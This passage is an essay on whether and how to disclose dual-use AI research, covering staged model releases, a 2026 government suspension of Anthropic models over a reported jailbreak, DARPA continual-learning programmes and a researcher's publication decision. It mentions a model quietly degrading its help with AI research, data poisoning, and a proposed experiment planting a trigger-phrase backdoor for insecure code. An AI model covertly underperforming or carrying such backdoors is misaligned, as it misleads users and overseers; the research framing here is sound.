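In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model without waiting for OpenAI, to show that withholding it was futile. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month. Engineers can usually fix a software flaw in that time, but nobody was going to fix people's readiness to believe what they read, which weakens the comparison. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to release a copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His restraint was not enough to keep the full model from the public, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest.

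Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that such models were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness, since defenders needed to study them. He recommended immediate release both times, despite changing his view of the danger, which should make others cautious about using his argument.

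In November OpenAI reported that it had so far found no strong evidence of misuse. The trial could not show whether the caution had worked or the model was never very dangerous. It did give OpenAI nine months in which to stop if it found serious misuse of the smaller versions. A researcher with a single idea has no smaller version to test first, though she could begin by describing the result.

### Advice without a reviewer, and a warning to officials

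In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, tried to turn such experiments into general advice. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations:

- Researchers should report more in their papers, including how much the work contributes, why they did it, what might follow from it and how much computing they used.
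- They should make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project.
- They should commend people who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review.
- They should also set up a separate process for judging papers by their risks.

The third recommendation would help the researcher most, because it applies while she can still change direction, before students have built their careers on the project. Reporting risks in a finished paper helps less, because the paper is about to give readers the method too. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that much AI research bypasses peer review, and it left funding decisions largely outside its scope. It therefore gave little guidance on what to do when a defence agency is the funder or the first to hear of an idea.

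In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing software that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it looked for them. In less than six hours it suggested 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many new ones that it predicted would be as deadly. They warned people selectively, publishing the general approach and these results but withholding the new molecules' structures and some details of how they had run the software. They had prepared the work for a conference held by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, so officials heard about it before the public did.

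The researchers could trust the Swiss government more than most recipients because Switzerland has signed the treaty banning chemical weapons, and its officials had no lawful use for the molecules except in defence. By contrast, an army that hears about a remedy for forgetting in machine learning models can lawfully want it.

### Restricted models and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic used restricted access on a much larger scale. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic said it did not intend to release the model generally, and it gave access only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

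The routine for disclosing security flaws suits this case much better than it suits a training method, even though the danger came from a whole model. The flaws were in products whose makers could patch them, and access before general release gave the makers time to do so.

The arrangement depends on the recipients, whose number grew quickly. On 2 June Anthropic said it would expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). If each organisation independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting someone misuse the model, this expansion would raise the chance of at least one misuse from 39% to 87%, though Anthropic could cut off an organisation that it caught. NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026) lists the US government among the organisations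 with access, and some of that government's agencies look for flaws in order to use them.

On the same day, President Trump signed an order on the most capable models. Under its voluntary framework, a developer would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Officials would help choose the partners, but Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. The government would use a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers, and the NSA would set the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

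Ten days later the government imposed a restriction anyway, through export law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave only a limited group access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

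The government was reportedly concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, that Amazon had discovered. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government had given it no detailed written explanation. A week later, in *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Transformer still could not establish whether the jailbreak was severe, or whether officials had acted out of concern for security, dislike of Anthropic or both. The defence department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before the company released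 Mythos Preview.

Security researchers objected that the order would hurt defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports a letter from more than 30 people in industry and universities who cited international competition and the need to patch networks. The objection is strongest if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, because defenders wanted the model for fixing code and attackers could have used other models.

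AI researchers had already complained about a restriction Anthropic itself had put on Fable 5. The model gave less help with developing advanced language models, and users could not see when this happened. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Visibility matters for science as well as courtesy, because if a model secretly gave worse help, the researcher might conclude that her remedy for forgetting had failed when the fault lay in the code the model wrote for her.

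### What happened to the framework

The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new system for detecting jailbreaks. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from the commerce secretary reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but it said this kind of government access process should not become permanent.

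An official said in early August that the administration had finished the framework for new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the White House did not publish it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asked which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

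A secret framework is a poor substitute for the deadline in software disclosure. A browser maker knows how many days it has and what will happen when they run out. A developer that has to guess which rules apply may agree to whatever officials ask, particularly given Emil Michael's warning, reported in the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but its complaint that nobody has published thresholds or named a responsible agency is fair. Some secrecy is defensible, because developers could tune a model to score just below a published threshold. That risk would justify hiding the test questions, but not the rules on who takes part and how long the government may take.

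By December the administration was working mainly through the voluntary accord that six companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety.

### Limits on models and limits on papers

None of these measures restricts what a researcher may publish about a training method. The June order controlled access to two running models, and the framework concerns models that pass a test of hacking ability. A professor who wrote a paper on continual learning that June could publish it as freely as before, even if she could not use Fable 5 to check her code.

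Restrictions on models are also much easier to reverse. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening and restored it 19 days later. If the government was wrong, users lost less than three weeks of access, and if it was right, the shutdown prevented further use while Anthropic worked on the safeguards. No one can recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a reason for more care before publishing a dangerous paper, but it also makes mandatory review harder to justify, because officials would have to act before anyone outside could judge the danger.

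Published weights lie between the two. They contain a working capability, as a hosted model does, but the developer can't withdraw them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. If the researcher trained a capable model with her method, she could publish the paper but keep the weights, letting outsiders use the model through a website. Withholding the weights would keep back most of the danger from a model like Mythos, but her paper would still give a well-equipped laboratory most of what it needed to use her idea.

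Restricting access to an AI model does not contain knowledge gained with it once people have written that knowledge down. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that officials and companies at the December meeting discussed recent findings by American AI companies that affect the security of encryption now in use. They repeated the government's assessment that the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government has long encouraged organisations to move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers, but replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and armies takes years. Because the government has agencies that break encryption as well as agencies that protect it, outsiders would need to see at least some of the evidence before relying on its reassurance.

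## Brain-inspired research as a worked case

American defence and intelligence agencies have funded brain-inspired computing since at least 2008, and much of the resulting work is public. The researcher with a remedy for forgetting needs to know what that work contains before she can judge what her own idea would add.

### SyNAPSE

Ordinary computers spend a lot of energy moving data between a processor and a separate memory. DARPA set up SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics) to develop hardware that keeps the two together, as a brain does. IBM, which designed the programme's best-known chip, said in 2014 that DARPA had given the project about $53 million since 2008.

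The chip, TrueNorth, has one million artificial neurons and 256 million connections between them, spread over 4,096 small cores, each with its own memory. IBM described it in the journal *Science* and began looking for customers and partners, according to Electronics360's *IBM seeks customers for neural network breakthrough*. DARPA said in *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) that the design needed 100 times less power for complex processing than the best existing chips.

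The military interest was public from the start. Defense One's *5 billion-transistor chip functions like a human brain* (2014) noted that TrueNorth's low power use suited it to unmanned vehicles, ground robots and remote sensors. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later hired IBM to build a larger system from these chips. I-Connect007's *U.S. Air Force Research Lab Taps IBM to Build Brain-Inspired AI Supercomputing* reports that TrueNorth came close to the best accuracy of the time on a standard test with 100 kinds of image, while processing more than 1,500 images a second on a fifth of a watt.

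Anyone could learn from the *Science* paper how the chip worked, but a rival would still have needed a design team and an advanced chip factory to build one. Publishing a training method gives away more, because a reader can try it on rented processors the same week.

### Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme is much closer to the researcher's idea. DARPA said in *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) that it would draw on biology to build systems that adapt to new circumstances without forgetting. Some teams built complete systems, while others studied the biological mechanisms of learning. DARPA's programme page, *Lifelong Learning Machines*, explains that AI's inability to adapt is especially limiting for the military, which can face unpredictable situations. The page lists the programme as complete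 and does not give a budget.

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme tested its five systems, each in a different simulated setting: searching a building, flying a drone, driving, exploring an open world or playing the strategy game StarCraft. To count as a lifelong learner, a system had to keep learning from a stream of new and repeated tasks, use what it had learned to do better on other tasks, and keep doing both indefinitely with limited memory and time. A system can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a network that retains its old skills too strongly may be slow to learn new ones. Baker and colleagues therefore concluded that no single score was enough.

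DARPA cleared that paper for unlimited distribution, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the tests released its scoring software. Baker and colleagues treated the five systems as black boxes and left descriptions of how they work to the teams' own papers.

By then, some of the researchers DARPA paid had published a remedy for forgetting. Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias described it in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020). The hippocampus appears to replay past experiences during rest, which may help the cortex to keep them. Their network similarly generates rough imitations of what it learned earlier and trains on them alongside the new material, so it doesn't need to store old examples. It learned 100 kinds of image in ten batches and did better than other methods that stored no old examples. The researchers put the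 code online.

The researcher can read all of this, but she knows much less about military use. In October 2021 the agency held a session on moving the programme's results into "deployed self-learning systems" (DARPA, *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop*, 2021). She cannot tell from the open papers how far that got.

### MICrONS

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) in 2016 to find out how the cortex computes and to use the answer in machine learning. Press reports put the cost at about $100 million.

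The teams showed films to a mouse and recorded the activity of neurons in its visual cortex. They then cut about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed each slice with electron microscopes and used machine learning to trace the neurons from one slice to the next. The result covers more than 500 million synapses (the junctions between neurons) and the activity of more than 70,000 neurons, according to a description quoted by a reader of Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023).

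The main papers appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, but the teams had posted the data publicly years earlier. MICrONS has so far done more for neuroscience than for machine learning. One of its more direct contributions to AI came in 2019, when Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does. The classifier was more accurate on noisy and deliberately altered images, which is useful but far from a new theory of learning.

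### AI Forge

DARPA returned to continual learning in June 2026, when it launched a programme of university-led projects with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The projects address security problems that companies neglect because the work has no immediate commercial use. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a forum in which universities would work with government and AI companies, which would give them access to their models and computing power. The leading American AI companies may therefore learn of the results as soon as the military does.

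DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for applicants, lists securing systems that learn continuously among its research challenges. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. It says that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks universities to reduce those risks. An enemy could feed a system misleading examples, so DARPA wants ways to tell such an attack from an ordinary change in the data, to remove harmful lessons without retraining the whole model, and to prevent gradual damage.

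DARPA offers no measurements to support its position, which is a premise for the research it wants. The position is also a judgement about using these systems, so it doesn't help the researcher decide whether to publish a way of building them. But she can learn from it what the agency thinks it lacks. A technique for removing poisoned lessons would directly answer DARPA's question. Her remedy would make continual learning more attractive to the military, and might also make a poisoned lesson last longer.

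### How Byrnes divides the brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the non-profit Astera Institute (*My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*), gives the most detailed advice on which brain research to speed up. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn and reason on principles similar to the brain's. His latest views are in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announced his January 2026 revision.

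Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions run large learning algorithms that start with nothing useful in them and learn over a lifetime, much as a neural network starts from random weights. He calls this learning from scratch. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that steer this learning by marking some things as good, such as eating when hungry, and others as bad, such as pain.

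Engineers would call this arrangement reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The steering circuits calculate the reward, and the learning regions work out how to get more of it. Byrnes thinks that compassion and the sense of justice also ultimately come from the steering circuits. He points out that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random for ever if programmers set its reward to zero, and would never start fighting for justice. This is good evidence that a learner needs some source of goals, but weaker evidence that human morality comes from the particular circuits he has in mind.

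Whoever builds a brain-like AGI will have to write its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that makes the system care whether people live or die. Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to work out human social instincts first and the brain's learning algorithms much later. If they do it the other way round, people will have very capable systems without knowing how to make them kind. In the *Conclusion* of his series (2026), he gives research on social instincts five stars out of five, and research on the details of the brain's learning algorithms minus five.

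He says neuroscientists have mostly done the opposite, publishing many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards and practically none on how it decides what to reward. Even a project to check his own claims about the brain gets only three stars, partly because some of the work would come uncomfortably close to the learning algorithms.

The revised series also covers continual learning. Programmers can choose what a brain-like AGI experiences at first, which Byrnes compares to a childhood, but it will keep learning after deployment. He expects it to settle into whatever behaviour suits its reward function there, regardless of its early training. A remedy for forgetting probably would not prevent this, because grown children usually remember what their parents taught them but stop following it when something else suits them better.

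### Why he favours wiring maps

Byrnes argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect, was good for AI safety. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. In machine learning terms, it is a set of trained weights, which reveals only indirectly how the training worked. He expects the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, to contain hundreds of specialised innate circuits, and a map should help a great deal in finding out what each one does.

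If he is right, IARPA was looking for a learning algorithm in a wiring map, which reveals little about one. The modest gains for machine learning fit his argument, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as the small sample or the short time since the main papers were published.

Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, agree with Byrnes that existing maps leave out the deep brain regions most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They argue that these circuits could give vital clues for designing reward functions. In their view, reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its inner drives untouched. Their support for Byrnes adds less than it might seem to, because Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay and Payne runs a brain-mapping organisation that Marblestone's group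 helped to set up.

Timing is another difficulty. Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy" to hope for maps of whole human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer who worked on the fruit fly map at Princeton replied that even a whole mouse brain in about a decade was somewhat optimistic, since people still have to correct the computer's tracing by hand. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the field's next progress. AI could remove the need for hand correction, but AI that good might speed up work on the learning algorithms just as much.

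### What his critics dispute

Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, reject learning from scratch. They think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are right, the two kinds of machinery are harder to separate, and research on the cortex might reveal something about human values as well as learning. Byrnes's rating of minus five stars would then be too harsh.

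Other critics doubt that AI researchers can learn much from the brain. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* (2023), a blog post from the software company Galois, notes that AGI might come from networks that look very little like a brain. In the better-known *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods built on people's ideas of how minds work.

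The success of large language models supports Sutton's view, and Byrnes's ranking depends on Sutton being at least partly wrong. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they transform the world. If they don't level off, AGI will arrive by another route and it will matter much less when anyone decodes the cortex. Still, brain-inspired methods have helped with the narrower problem of forgetting. Kim and Choi's index of old memories roughly doubled their model's final accuracy. The resemblance to the hippocampus may have had little to do with that gain, but a team that copies the method gets the improvement either way.

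Some safety researchers worry more than Byrnes does about whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain. Many of them would welcome a finished copy, because it would have roughly human values, but they object to the research needed to make one. An emulation needs accurate models of single neurons, of learning over hours and days, and of many brain regions, and scientists will complete some of these long before the rest. AI companies could then use the finished parts to build something powerful without human values. On this view, a project that gets 60% of the way does harm, and most projects won't be finished.

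Scientists might fill the gaps with machine learning, but the critics think this would make matters worse. Training can easily find a working substitute for a missing part, but is much less likely to find what a human brain does there. A secret project could avoid handing over the parts if it could keep its staff and methods from leaking for many years.

Byrnes shares some of this pessimism. He expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI, and that someone would build it first. He still supports mapping the brain for the sake of the steering circuits, and some critics of emulation accept that mapping may be an exception. The weak point in his case is that better microscopes and tracing software work equally well on the cortex, so they also help people who want the learning algorithms, and those people now have a lot of money.

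SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish, a company developing brain-inspired AI, was worth $2.5 billion after the round. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, Flourish wants to find the brain's "core algorithm" and build systems that learn continuously on far less power. The reported $500 million is more than nine times what DARPA gave IBM for SyNAPSE.

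### The decision about a general remark

In the first case, the researcher only wants to suggest on a forum that a network might forget less if, like the hippocampus, it kept an index of where old memories are stored and protected those locations during later training.

She starts with what the funded programme has published. The L2M papers describe a different remedy, based on replay. But Kim and Choi published this idea in 2026 with a working method, so a reader of their paper would learn nothing new from her remark. Flourish employs neuroscientists who presumably know the literature on the hippocampus, and a foreign laboratory that follows the field has probably already read Kim and Choi. The remark also does little for safety, though it might prompt someone to ask what else such an index would protect.

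In this case she hardly needs to consult anyone, and she can post the remark, citing the paper. Asking a defence agency for its opinion would only draw attention to the remark.

Most remarks are less obviously public than this one, and researchers easily persuade themselves that an idea is implicit in other people's work. She can check by giving a colleague or an AI model the relevant papers and asking what to try next, without mentioning her idea. If her idea is among the first few suggestions, others will find it soon. If it comes up twenty-third in a list of thirty, the papers do not really contain it, because nobody reading them would know to pick it out.

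The answer would be different in a few cases. If the remark depends on an obscure finding about the hippocampus that no machine learning paper has used, she should talk to one or two careful people before posting. She might also have private test results that a confident tone could reveal. If she is a well-known specialist, even a passing comment could lead several laboratories to pursue one candidate out of many. If she holds a restricted DARPA award and the remark came from that work, she would need approval to post it.

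### The decision about a tested method

Now suppose she has spent a year on experiments. In this invented version, her method lets a large language model learn 50 batches of material in a row and keep 95% of its early accuracy, compared with 60% for the best published method. Her method adds only 5% to the cost of training.

Nothing in the open L2M papers comes close to her method. DARPA may have something better from its restricted work, but she has no evidence of it, and it would affect only one of the parties who might use her paper. Her tests have also increased both the harm and the benefits she can expect from publishing, because they suggest the method is more likely to work.

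Large laboratories and Flourish could use the method within weeks. Hospitals and small universities would gain too, because 5% is within their means. Far fewer people work on the safety of brain-like AGI. Byrnes cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide, and guesses that well under 1% of it goes to technical work unrelated to language models. That is less than $1.5 million a year, and Flourish raised more than 300 times as much in one round. But her method is for language models, and most of the safety money goes to language models and governance, so some groups could study it properly.

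She can partly measure whether the method helps safety. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training, even on harmless material, can weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, which is a form of forgetting. She could train one copy of a model on hospital records with her method and another without it, then compare how often each still refuses. She could also plant a hidden bad habit in a model, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and test whether her method makes the habit harder to train away.

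Byrnes's star ratings are less useful here than they first appear. He objects to working out the brain's own learning algorithms, and a technique that borrows one idea from the hippocampus to reduce forgetting in a language model may have little to do with them. A researcher developing such a technique could test it on a program that learns from scratch by trial and error. If the program suddenly masters many unrelated tasks, that is a warning sign that the technique may be much more general than a remedy for forgetting.

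She should consult about three people: a specialist in continual learning who can check the result, a safety researcher from outside her own circle, and someone who knows how armies or criminals might use it. Only the specialist needs to see the method, since the other two can judge from the measurements and a description of what the model can now do. She should ask each for an opinion before they hear what the others think, and keep a list of who knows what.

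A defence agency is a poor first choice, since it has nothing to patch and may want the method. Byrnes's experience is relevant if she is tempted to pay for the safety experiments with AI Forge money. He looked early on for projects that would satisfy a conventional funder and also help AGI safety, and found the compromise even worse than people had warned him.

Her best plan is probably to delay publication for a fixed six months. She publishes a cryptographic commitment now to protect her claim to the idea, then runs the two experiments with a safety group during the delay. If the results aren't alarming, she publishes the method with the safety results but withholds the trained weights of any capable model. She could withhold the code a little longer.

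Never publishing would protect less than it seems to, because the problem is popular and well funded. Two teams published brain-inspired remedies in 2026 alone. If someone else would find her method within a year or so, staying silent makes hospitals wait that long and leaves the safety experiments undone, while the richest laboratories may find it first and tell nobody. Someone who thinks even a few months' delay in AI progress is very valuable could reasonably disagree and wait until another team was about to publish.

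Several discoveries during the six months would change the plan.

| What she learns | What she should do about the tested method |
|---|---|
| Another team has posted a similar method | Publish at once with whatever safety results she has, because waiting now protects little |
| No safety group has time to run the experiments | Run the simpler ones herself and shorten the delay |
| The method keeps safety training intact and does not entrench bad habits | Publish early and lead with that finding |
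| It makes planted habits much harder to remove | Tell the safety teams at model developers first, and publish once they have a way to detect or undo the habits |
| It also makes blank-start programs learn far faster | Withhold the method, consult more widely and follow the majority |
| A defence agency already has a working version | Change little, unless inspectors or civilian defenders need the details, which would favour publishing |
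| Her university has accepted a contract that covers the work | Find out what the contract allows before sharing anything further |

The blank-start result would be the hardest to act on, because she could not explain her worry to many people without telling them what to look for. She could give them the measurements but share the mechanism only with the specialist who checked it. If most of them still thought she should publish, she would have to consider that they had judged the danger without knowing the mechanism, and ask one or two of them to look at the method before she went ahead.
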